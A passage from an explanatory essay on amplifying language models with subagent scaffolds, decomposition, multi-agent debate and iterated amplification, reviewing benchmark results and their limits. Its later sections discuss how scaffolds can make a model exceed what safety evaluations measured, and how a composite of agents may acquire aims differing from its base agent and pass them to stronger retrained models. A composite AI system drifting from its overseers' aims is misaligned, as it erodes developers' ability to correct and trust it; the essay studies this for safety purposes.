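3. The leader writes code, which can search the prompt, cut it into pieces, call a subagent on each piece and store the replies in new variables.
4. The scaffold runs the code and shows the leader only the beginning of whatever the code printed.
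5. The leader keeps writing code until it sets a variable named Final. The scaffold returns the contents of that variable as the answer.

The prompt variable works like the pointers in Ought's schemes, so the leader can pass on text it has never read. The leader also calls subagents through code, so a three-line loop can call one on each of 10,000 lines of text. If the leader had to write out every request, it could delegate only as many tasks as it had room to describe.

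Zhang and colleagues tried this on four kinds of task. OOLONG asks for totals over a long list, whose entries the model first has to sort into categories by their meaning. OOLONG-Pairs asks for every pair of entries that meets some condition. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about large collections of program files, and the version of BrowseComp-Plus they used asks questions whose answers are scattered over 1,000 documents. With one level of subagents, the subagents simply answer. With two or three levels, they get Python sessions of their own and can call further subagents. The scores are out of 100:

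| Model | Arrangement | OOLONG-Pairs | OOLONG | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Alone | 0.1 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | Code, no subagents | 43.9 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5 | One level | 58.0 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 | Two levels | 65.5 | 56.5 | 66.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | Three levels | 76.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Alone | 0.1 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
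| Qwen3-Coder | Code, no subagents | 17.3 | 43.5 | 66.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | One level | 23.1 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Two levels | 19.0 | 26.0 | 54.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Three levels | 21.1 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 68.7 |

GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, although the input filled only about an eighth of its context window. The task required too many comparisons to work through in a single answer, since a list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs. Letting the model write code raised the score to 43.9 without subagents, and adding three levels of subagents raised it to 76.0. The code environment therefore accounted for 58% of the 75.9-point gain, and the subagents for 42%.

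On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly the whole gain came from the environment. The documents run to at least six million tokens, so GPT-5 couldn't read them until the scaffold put them in a variable. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94 on the benchmark with GPT-5 once its input was in a file. On OOLONG, the gain came from subagents. Code alone lowered GPT-5's score by 8 points, and adding one level of subagents then raised it by 20. A program can count entries but can't interpret them. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, a leader without subagents resorted to searching for keywords, while a leader with subagents had a model read each line.

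How much the subagents contribute also depends on the rest of the scaffold. Another design, CodeAct, puts the whole prompt into the model's context and also lets the model write code. It scored 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs with subagents and 24.7 with a search tool instead.

The subagents in the GPT-5 runs were copies of GPT-5-mini, a smaller and weaker model. Strictly speaking, this makes the composite a mixture of two agents, but the gain can't have come from a stronger helper, which was the problem with many of the experiments on hints. (Qwen3-Coder appears to have called itself.)

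A larger budget doesn't explain the result on OOLONG-Pairs either. GPT-5 alone cost an average of 16 cents per question, the version with code but no subagents 69 cents, and the version with three levels 39 cents. Adding subagents to the code version therefore raised the score and lowered the cost. GPT-5 alone could have made two attempts for 39 cents, but it scores 0.1 on this task, so a second attempt wouldn't have brought it near 76. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the test has only 20 questions and costs varied widely between runs.

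Deeper recursion didn't reliably help. Adding a third level lowered GPT-5's score on CodeQA from 66 to 58, and adding a second lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG from 48 to 26. Qwen3-Coder often makes syntax errors. With one level, only the leader writes code, but from the second level on, subagents write it too and can make the same errors.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the scaffold on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with short inputs that need long chains of reasoning. One level of subagents raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints about how to break the problems up, the overall score reached 65.6% and mathematics recovered to 32.0%. So on some subjects GPT-5.2 split the problems badly, and people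 had to supply part of the plan. The researchers did not test code without subagents on these problems, and the subagents may have contributed little to the chess gain, since a program can search through chess moves without a language model.

### When does splitting a task add little or nothing?

Splitting a task helps most when a model can do the parts but fails at the whole. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap on 180 everyday questions that each need one commonsense judgement and one arithmetic step. In a similar question, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all the electrical items have to go into a weatherproof cabinet. How many items go into the cabinet? The answer is 5.

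When Alazraki and colleagues asked for the two steps separately, 16 models got both right 80% of the time on average. The same models got the full question right only 51% of the time. People with no special training did about as well on the full questions (83%) as on the separate steps (79%).

That leaves an average gap of 29 percentage points for decomposition to close. Self-ask, the decomposition method tested, prompts a model to write and answer follow-up questions before it gives its final answer. It narrowed the gap only to 27 points. The effect varied by model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.3% to 44.4%, while Art 3B fell from 33.9% to 20.0%.

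Self-ask happens within a single response, though, so it doesn't test subagents. A subagent asked which items are electrical doesn't need to know how many there are, and most models did somewhat worse on that step when the researchers added the numbers. Separate calls might therefore close more of the gap. They probably wouldn't reach 80%, because people wrote the separate questions, and the arithmetic question already contained the right answer to the commonsense one. The models tested were also open models with at most 141 billion parameters, well behind the best current ones.

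On Bamboogle, the same 16 models got both steps right 53% of the time and the full question right 52% of the time, which leaves little for subagents to recover. Over 80% of the models' failures there involved a step they couldn't answer even on its own. Alazraki and colleagues had the models reason before answering, which may already provide much of what Qwen2.5-72B gained from separate calls on the same question set.

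Splitting a task can also make it harder. In *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026), models solve programming problems by planning a set of functions and then writing each one in a separate call, which sees the plan but not the code for the other functions. This method is attractive because it can combine different versions of the functions. With six functions and eight versions of each, 49 calls (one for the plan) give 8⁶ = 262,144 complete programs, which can be searched with a test suite for one that works.

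But functions written apart may not fit together, because the plan has to contain everything they need to agree on. A single attempt by a frozen Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded 3 percentage points less often in this format than in the usual one, and a larger model, Code World Model 32B, also did worse. Decugis and colleagues responded by training the models to decompose. The table shows how many problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, Qwen 2.5 7B then solved within a given number of tokens:

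| Tokens per problem | Frozen, whole programs | Trained on whole programs | Trained to decompose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 16% | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 48% |

Even after training, decomposition did worse at moderate budgets and better only from about 50,000 tokens. Other ways of training on whole programs came closer, reaching 46% at the largest budget. On the easy problems in the set, the model trained to decompose did worse than the untrained model it started from. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method solved 14.5% of a set of contest problems, while ordinary attempts using the same number of tokens solved 26.6%.

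Token counts also understate how much computation the method needs, because they leave out running the candidate programs. In one set-up, the model took 42 seconds to write the pieces for 512 programs, and testing those programs took 11,878 seconds of processor time. Writing 16 ordinary programs took 108 seconds and testing them took 371. The method may still be worthwhile where ordinary processors are cheap and the chips that run language models are scarce, but it requires tests that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

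How finely to split a task matters too. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, used 40 invented sales, many of them between European countries, on which an agent had to work out the value added tax. The job has five steps: classify the goods or services, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the supplier or the customer accounts for the tax. A program gave these steps to between one and five workers, all running the same model, checked the form of their replies and had them retry if a check failed. For comparison, a single agent did the whole job without that program. Each arrangement handled every case five times, which makes 200 runs. The last three columns count the runs that first went wrong at each step:

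| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Country | Rate | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 11,899 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

Agents that did the whole job often picked the wrong country's rules. Splitting the job among five workers mostly avoided that mistake but moved the errors to the final decision, where one worker had to combine everything the others had found. Of the five workers' 46 failures, 39 came at that step.

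Two or three workers did best, but their lead over a single agent might come from using more tokens. Santos gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples, so it used 13,230 tokens per case, within 10% of what two workers used. It scored 76.5%, 6.5 percentage points lower than two workers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 16.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher, so 40 cases are too few to rule out that the extra tokens explain it. Several attempts and a vote might also have been a better use of the single agent's extra tokens than a longer prompt.

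Another of Santos's tests, which studied how well each arrangement recovers from failures, suggests the same. When Santos forced a worker to time out and start again, the arrangement with one worker scored 88.0%, higher than any arrangement in the main test, though it used about three times as many tokens as before. When Santos instead inserted one false record that looked valid, every arrangement did worse, especially the finely split ones. The checks covered only a record's form, so they couldn't detect that its content was false.

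### What happens at equal compute?

Several studies have compared single agents and groups more systematically. Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five kinds of group the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several facts in sequence. One kind of group had a planner that passed steps to a chain of workers. In the other four, the agents worked on separate subtasks, took on roles such as fact-finder and sceptic, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose.

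With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% over four models and two sets of questions, compared with 38.0% for the debaters, 37.6% for the chain of workers and 34.2% for the group with separate subtasks. With 100 tokens, the debaters led the single agent by 37.0% to 29.0%, but 100 tokens is too few for any of them to reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

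Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like an exception, but debate probably used more of its token budget than the single agent did. With a budget of 500 tokens on one set of questions, debate scored 66.0% and the single agent 60.0%. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to Gemini tends to stop thinking well before it reaches its limit, while several calls together produce more visible thinking from the same nominal budget.

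Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a controlled experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds. Each debate took 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 independent attempts, because from the second round on each copy also read the other four's answers. The debates got 56.7% of the questions right. A vote among 16 independent attempts got 58.1% with fewer tokens, though a difference this small could be chance. Another design, in which the model reads several answers and writes a combined one, scored 7.2 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens.

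Debate also made all five copies settle on the same wrong answer more often, on 16.4% of questions compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. Disagreement among copies is one of the few signs that a composite's answer is doubtful, and debate makes that sign less reliable.

In all of these tests, every copy could see the whole question, so no copy had information that the others lacked. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tried a task in which the information was divided among five copies, which had to pick the right candidate out of four. Every copy saw four shared facts, which favoured a wrong candidate, and two of six private facts, which favoured the right one. The copies could have solved the task by pooling what they knew. Debate got 18.2% right, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A vote among copies that saw only their own facts got 1.0% right with nearly the same number of tokens.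 All five copies mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. A single call given every fact got 92.5% right with about a thirtieth of the tokens.

These failures came from a small model, and a stronger one might share its information. But they suggest not splitting information among agents when one can comfortably read all of it. OOLONG-Pairs is different because GPT-5 couldn't make good use of the full input, which is the condition under which Tran and Kiela's theory allows a group of agents to outperform a single agent.

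*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tries to account for both sides of the dispute with one model. It compares Tran and Kiela's argument with a proof that the relative advantage of a group of agents grows with a task's depth and width, and with MAKER's million steps without an error. It attributes such disagreements to different assumptions about information, context, communication and compute. In its model, a call's chance of failure depends on how much text it must read and how much thinking it may do. Splitting a task gives each call less to read, but also a smaller share of a fixed thinking budget.

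The model also shows when more copies should do better than more thinking. Suppose each copy fails with probability ε, and a fraction ρ of those failures affects every copy at once. More copies can remove the separate failures but not the shared ones, so the failure rate can't fall below ρε. A single agent that thinks for longer has its own lower limit, ε∞. Suppose that limit is 10% and each copy fails 20% of the time. If a quarter of the copies' failures are shared, their lower limit is 5%, so enough copies will do better than the single agent. If three-quarters are shared, the copies can't get below 15%, and longer thinking does better.

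### Which tasks benefit from more agents?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. Each arrangement had the same prompts, tools and compute budget on six kinds of practical work, including web research, software repair and financial analysis. In some arrangements a central agent directed the others, in some the agents talked to each other as equals, and some used both methods. In others, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results.

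Whether a task divides into independent parts made a large difference. On financial analysis, agents under central direction did 80.8% better than a single agent in relative terms, which is about the size of a rise from 30% to 54%. Agents that talked as equals gained 9.2% on web research, where it helps to search several places at once. On a planning task set in a game, where each step limits the next, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

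Groups also did relatively worse on tasks that require many tools, such as office work with 16 tools. Kim and colleagues explain that when the total number of tokens is fixed, each agent in a group has too few to use the tools properly. A central agent that checked the others' work helped contain mistakes. By their measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under central direction.

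The single agent's own success rate is another predictor. Once it exceeded about 45%, adding agents tended to lower performance, because the overhead of coordination outweighed the remaining room for improvement. This pattern comes from six benchmarks and may not hold everywhere. Santos's single agent was right 75.5% of the time, yet two workers appeared to do better. The statistical model built from such features picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting how much one will gain.

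Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the comparisons as matched by number of iterations, so "the same compute" may still mean different token counts and costs. The audit could use 18 comparisons from this work, all on software and command-line tasks. In these, the centrally directed groups averaged 4.2 points below the single agent and scored higher in five.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names two conditions, besides dividing up information, under which communication can raise accuracy. The first is an outside check that can keep good changes and reject bad ones, as a test suite does for code. The second is that the agents are different models that make different mistakes, though this may not be enough. Mixing Llama with a Qwen model made the errors less alike but barely changed the accuracy of a vote.

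### Can we tell how much large teams of agents add?

Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal test. Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic attributes much of the advantage to additional compute. Some of the most striking results of 2026 did not include a comparison with a single agent.

*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem limits how much quantum computers can gain on yes-or-no questions about random inputs. The system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run.

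This shows that the whole system can do remarkable work, but measuring amplification requires comparing it with the same model working without subagents, and only the whole system was measured. The model might have found the proof in a single long run, or through repeated independent attempts, with a proof checker to pick out the one that worked. We also can't calculate the system's own success rate from a reported success, because we don't know how many other problems it failed to solve.

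In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. The agents got information from the databases that wasn't in their weights, and they may have got some from people too. According to CNN's October 2026 article *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in September that Anthropic doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.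 If people did guide the search, they played a part like the person's in Christiano's salt and sugar example and deserve some of the credit.

The search took 19,950 agent-hours, so repeating it with one agent at the same pace would be impractical, taking more than two years. A more useful comparison would take only another 21 hours. Anthropic could give 950 agents the same instructions and each its own share of the databases, prevent them from reading each other's work, and have a program collect the results. If these agents also found the enzyme system, the messages between the original agents added nothing to the discovery.

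## What does retraining add that extra computation cannot?

Retraining can move some of the work of a search into the model's weights, so that the model gives the answer, or at least a better first guess, in a single call. Without retraining, a 21-hour search by 950 agents leaves the model unchanged. The results are stored in files, and a similar question later would take a similar search.

Christiano's plan for overseeing AI systems combines the two methods in a loop called iterated amplification:

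1. Several calls to an agent form a composite, which answers a large number of questions.
2. Developers train a model to give the composite's answers directly. This step is distillation.
3. The trained model becomes the new agent, and the loop starts again.

The composite should always be somewhat better than the agent it is built from, so each time retraining brings the agent up to the composite's level, the next composite should be better still. If each retrained agent matched its composite perfectly, ten rounds would produce a model that answered in one call as well as a tree ten levels deep, and endless rounds would lead to HCH.

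### How did AlphaGo Zero teach itself?

The best-known loop of this kind produced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind (2017) described the program as its own teacher, since it started from random play and learned only from games against itself. A day later, Christiano pointed out the resemblance to his proposal in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.

The agent is a neural network that takes a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The composite is a search, which ran 1,600 simulations before each move during training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a simulation as follows:

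1. The program plays forward from the current position without touching the real board. At each point it picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move. The other is a bonus, which is larger if the network rates the move as likely and shrinks as more simulations try it.
2. When the program reaches a position that is new to the search, the network rates the moves there and estimates who will win.
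3. The program adds this estimate to the average for every move on the path.

After the last simulation, the program plays one of the moves that the simulations tried most often. It saves the share of simulations that went to each move, and it saves the winner when the game ends. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to those shares and its forecasts closer to the results. The next games use the updated network, which makes the search stronger too.

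The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. At roughly 200 moves per game, that was about 1.6 trillion simulations. A frozen network couldn't run that many simulations before every move, but the trained network could use what it had learned from them.

A second run lasted 40 days and used a larger network. Silver and colleagues then compared several Go programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning:

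| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone, playing its most probable move, came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched ahead using 176 graphics processors. Training had put much of the benefit of search into a single call to the network. Searching for five seconds per move still added 2,130 points to the same network's rating. If the scale held over such a large gap, that would mean odds of about 200,000 to 1 against the network alone.

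The rules of Go made this much easier than it would be for most tasks. They determine what position each move leads to, so a search can look ahead without guessing, and they determine who won. As a comment on Christiano's post put it, somebody wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, so the training always has a real result to learn from. Someone designing a city's transit system has neither advantage. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running experiments.

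### Can the loop work without anyone keeping score?

Christiano and colleagues ran those experiments in 2018, on five small puzzles. In one of them, the network saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. If σ is the shuffle and x the item's starting place, the composite used two facts:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find an item's place after 63 shuffles, the composite ran the network to predict the item's place after 31, ran it again from there for another 31, and looked up where the last shuffle moved the item.

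The network started with random weights, so its first replies were useless. But the composite could work out two or three shuffles by looking them up, and the network learned to imitate those answers. The composite could then use the network to work out up to seven shuffles and, as training continued, up to 15, 31 and 63. Without the trained network, working out 63 shuffles would take 63 look-ups.

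No person took part; a hand-written program split the questions. A second network learned to imitate the program so that the researchers didn't have to call the program every time. They called it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, while the networks they trained on correct answers for comparison took tens of millions of examples. The loop learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than those networks, and used about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI said the team was trying to match ordinary training with less information, not to surpass it.

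So the loop can be stable without a score, but in these experiments somebody already knew how to split each puzzle perfectly, and every look-up returned a correct result. Christiano and colleagues said the experiments didn't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The networks were also always less accurate than the composites they imitated, so each round lost a little of what amplification had gained.

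### Why does a frozen agent become too expensive?

A frozen agent can go through the same rounds without training if each composite calls the previous one, but the number of calls then multiplies with each round. If each composite makes ten calls to the system it is built from, A⁺ requires ten calls to A, A⁺⁺ requires a hundred, and the sixth round requires a million.

Now suppose that developers distil each composite before they build the next one, and that 10,000 questions are enough to train a perfect copy. Each new composite then takes only ten calls per question, plus the calls that produced the training answers:

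| Round | Calls per question, frozen agent | Calls per question, with distillation | Calls spent on training answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 500,000 |
| 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 800,000 |

In the 2018 experiments, training a network on an answer took about as much computation as producing the answer. If that held here, the whole retraining programme up to the sixth round would take the equivalent of a million calls, as many as the frozen agent would need for a single question at that round. At a tenth of a cent per call, answering one question with the frozen agent at the ninth round would cost a million dollars.

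For a shallow composite, the frozen agent may use less computation overall. At the second round, distillation saves 90 calls per question but takes the equivalent of 200,000 calls to set up, so it reduces total computation only after about 2,200 questions. The figure of 10,000 training questions is also invented, and a network that starts from random weights would need far more.

A scaffold can reduce the computation a frozen agent needs by storing answers, since large trees often contain the same question many times. But a stored answer helps only when the exact question comes up again, whereas a trained model may also answer new questions of the same kind.

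An agent that isn't retrained is limited by how much computation it can use. With enough calls, it could in principle work out anything that a trained model learns purely by imitating composites of it. In practice, a trained model doesn't always copy its teacher exactly, and sometimes the difference is an improvement.

### Is it better to split a task or to train on the answers?

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, compared the two approaches directly. They started with models that could do short versions of a task. In the first approach, the starting model answered each part of a longer problem and a fixed rule combined the answers. In the second, they trained the model on such combined answers for several rounds, with longer problems each time, and then had it answer whole problems in one pass. The last three columns show accuracy in percent:

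| Task | Starting model, whole problem | Starting model, problem split | Trained model, whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route through 2–13 rooms | 0.0 | 88.6 | 80.9 |
| Adding numbers of 8–23 digits | 0.0 | 23.2 | 93.7 |
| Finding the longest run of a repeated digit | 59.8 | 87.9 | 97.6 |
| Writing chains of 2–6 Bash commands | 5.2 | 94.9 | 88.1 |
| Questions that need two facts (9B model) | 43.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
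| Questions that need four facts (9B model) | 38.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 |

Splitting mostly did better where the combining rule always worked. For example, joining correct Bash commands with the right symbol always gives a correct chain, and the starting model got 118 of the 119 commands right. The exception is questions that need four facts, where four answers in a row have to be right.

The rule for addition cut both numbers into blocks, added each pair and wrote the results side by side. For 1160 + 2245, it added 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, which produced 33105 instead of 3405. It worked only when no digit had to be carried from one block to the next, which was true of 23.3% of the test sums.

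The trained model handled most of the other sums too. Shin and colleagues had filtered out every training example in which a digit crossed between blocks. The remaining examples still contained carrying within blocks, and the model apparently learned from them to carry elsewhere too. When trained without the filter, it averaged only 33.5%. The improvement therefore depended partly on people knowing where the rule failed. They could also have written a rule that passed the extra digit along, and the frozen model would then have done well too.

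Training could not teach the model to handle every case. In the task about repeated digits, the rule compares the longest run in each half of a string and keeps the longer one. For 01111 followed by 11200, it reports a run of four 1s, although the joined string contains six. Filtering removes such mistakes but leaves the model with no examples of runs longer than those in the halves. The trained model averaged 97.6%, but it was almost always wrong when a run across the join was three digits longer than any run in either half.

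For comparison, Shin and colleagues trained models on their own direct answers to the longer problems, and those models scored zero on sums with more than seven digits. The improvement therefore came from splitting the problems, not from more training alone.

Errors also built up over the rounds. In the first round, 90.6% of the combined Bash answers used for training were correct, but by the third only 80.6% were. Starting with a weaker model made the results worse. Models that could cross one room 99.4% of the time reached 80.9% on longer routes, while models that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

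Another test, which involved applying five operations to a string of letters, favours the frozen model more strongly. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress in 80 million tokens because no attempt was right. After brief training on combined answers, 77% of which were correct, reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 19.2% in 40 million tokens. But the frozen model was right 77.3% of the time when a program gave it the operations one by one.

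However, the frozen model needed a correct plan for every test problem and one call for each part, while the trained model needed neither. Retraining is therefore most attractive when there are many problems and nobody is available to split each one.

### Can training teach a model to delegate?

Splitting a task well is a skill, and retraining can improve it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was bad at using the recursive scaffold described earlier. The scaffold's designers, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, trained the model on 1,000 examples, and the result, RLM-Qwen3-8B, used the scaffold better. So a small model may have the knowledge that a composite needs and still be bad at directing the work.

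Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train delegation by reinforcement learning. One model plays every part in a tree of agents, and each agent gets its own reward:

reward = own success + λ × (average success of its subagents)

With λ = 0.4, an agent that completes its task earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27, if two of its three subagents succeed. Gandhi and colleagues average the subagents' scores because a bonus for every successful subagent would encourage the model to create subagents it doesn't need. They set λ to zero when the model already delegates enough.

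They tested the method on a crafting game in which making one item may first require making several others. After training on items four to six steps deep, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved harder tasks seven to nine steps deep, using chains of up to ten levels of agents. On tasks with independent parts, the trees of agents finished up to 2.5 times as fast as a single agent. The game can check whether each subagent made its item, but for questions about long transcripts, another model, GPT-5-mini, had to judge the subagents' work. The method therefore needs a source of reward, which Christiano's loop was meant to do without.

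Training for delegation can also carry over to much longer inputs. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a Qwen3 model inside the recursive scaffold on short tasks, using only the leader's part of each run, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the short and long tasks rose together. The same model trained without a scaffold often did better on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones.

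Their explanation is that each call still resembles those the model saw in training. A leader that has learned to cut a list into pieces and have a subagent label each piece can do the same with a list eight times as long, without giving any subagent an unusual input. The strategy can also transfer between subjects. A model trained to search for documents with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues also trained another model, RLM-27B, on simplified exercises with made-up replies from tools and subagents. Inside the same scaffold, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the model it started from and used about half as many tokens.

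Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage in models that could see only the current subtask. They trained some models to read the full record of steps and others to read only the frame for the subtask in progress, using the same worked solutions for both. With enough examples, the full-record models did as well as the others on new problems like those in training. But their accuracy collapsed on solutions only modestly longer than the training ones, while the subtask-only models stayed accurate on much longer solutions.

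The full record contains misleading clues. If the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, a model can learn to copy that result without doing the remaining steps. Yang and colleagues proved that a model can answer every question of the familiar kind correctly and still fail when given one of the subtasks alone.

Distillation carries the same risk. A model that only has to match the final answers may learn a shortcut, and nobody would notice until the problems changed. Christiano and colleagues noted that the trained agent discards the decomposition and may solve the whole problem in a completely different way. They saw this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be far more efficient.

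### Can sampling do better than retraining?

Retraining can also make a model worse. Barnes (2026) tested this in *Surprisal-Guided Selection* with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on writing fast code for graphics processors. An attempt succeeded if the code gave the right results and ran faster than a standard version, both of which a computer can check.

Barnes compared two ways of using 320 attempts across five tasks. One kept the model's weights frozen and counted the best attempt. The other used the attempts as practice, adjusting the weights after each batch. A single attempt by the frozen model succeeded 53.3% of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeded 99.9% of the time. The best version of the adjusted model scored 30.6%. On a wider set of 20 tasks, the frozen model solved 18 with 64 attempts.

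According to Barnes, the updates made the model concentrate on mediocre solutions that had worked early on, so it stopped producing the unusual ones that ran fastest. The frozen model had often assigned a low probability to its best code. When Barnes picked the least probable correct attempt, it was faster than the standard version 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the most probable one. These percentages come from only ten cases, so the difference could be chance.

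Comparing 30.6% with 99.9% is somewhat unfair to retraining, because the 30.6% appears to be a success rate per attempt. It is fairer to compare it with 53.3%. It is still puzzling that 30.6% is lower, since the procedure was supposed to keep the best version, including the one before any updates. The two figures may have been measured slightly differently.

Barnes also made only one to five updates, while another method needed about 50 to do well on scientific problems. The frozen model had already been trained with reinforcement learning on 80 tasks of the same kind, after which 98.4% of its code was correct. The result suggests that making only a few updates is a bad use of computation when a reliable test is available. It doesn't show that the model would have done as well without its earlier training.

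### What does this mean for safety testing?

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before deciding whether to release them. These tests may underestimate what a model will later be able to do if a better scaffold can make it more capable without changing its weights.

One way to measure this problem is by how much extra training would have had the same effect. By this measure, most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Suppose a rule requires safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ would be exempt, but a scaffold equivalent to a fivefold increase would make it perform like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

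The 2026 comparison by Sun and colleagues gives a newer, rougher estimate for longer inference. In about half of their settings, making 16 attempts per problem helped about as much as a phase of reinforcement learning, provided something could pick out the correct answer.

However, no single multiplier applies to every ability. Subagents made GPT-5.2 much better at chess but much worse at mathematics when it had no advice on how to split the problems. Someone who tested only mathematics, without that advice, would have concluded that the scaffold made the model less capable.

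The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one. Some dangerous tasks need no separate verifier. For example, an attacker can tell whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

Testers can allow for this by trying the best scaffolds available, spending as much per task as a determined attacker would, and leaving a margin for improvements they haven't foreseen. The margin is hard to choose. If each round of a composite multiplies the number of calls by ten, an attacker with a thousand times the tester's budget could afford three more rounds, though they wouldn't necessarily help.

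What users can do with a model also depends on how the developer releases it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse to retrain it for customers, but any customer can write a scaffold, so the company has to watch how people use the model and repeat its tests as scaffolds improve. If the company publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can then build a scaffold and train the model to use it. Training Qwen3-8B this way took only 1,000 examples.

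## Does the composite keep the aims of the agent it is built from?

Testing a model alone can also be misleading, because a model that follows the rules by itself may break them as part of a composite. For oversight, this matters more than any gain in ability. In Christiano's loop, the next agent learns what good behaviour is from the composite's answers. If the composite is more capable than the original agent but has different aims, training will pass those aims to a stronger agent, from which the next composite is built, and the developers will be less safe than if they had kept the weak agent they trusted.

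Christiano doesn't ask for agents with perfect values. He wants them to be corrigible, which means honest with the people they work for, willing to follow instructions and ready to help notice and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky doubted that a composite of such agents would have the same good aims. His argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. An agent's good aims affect an outcome only through what the agent understands.
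2. In a large bureaucracy of short-lived copies, no copy understands which of the system's actions have which consequences, or why.
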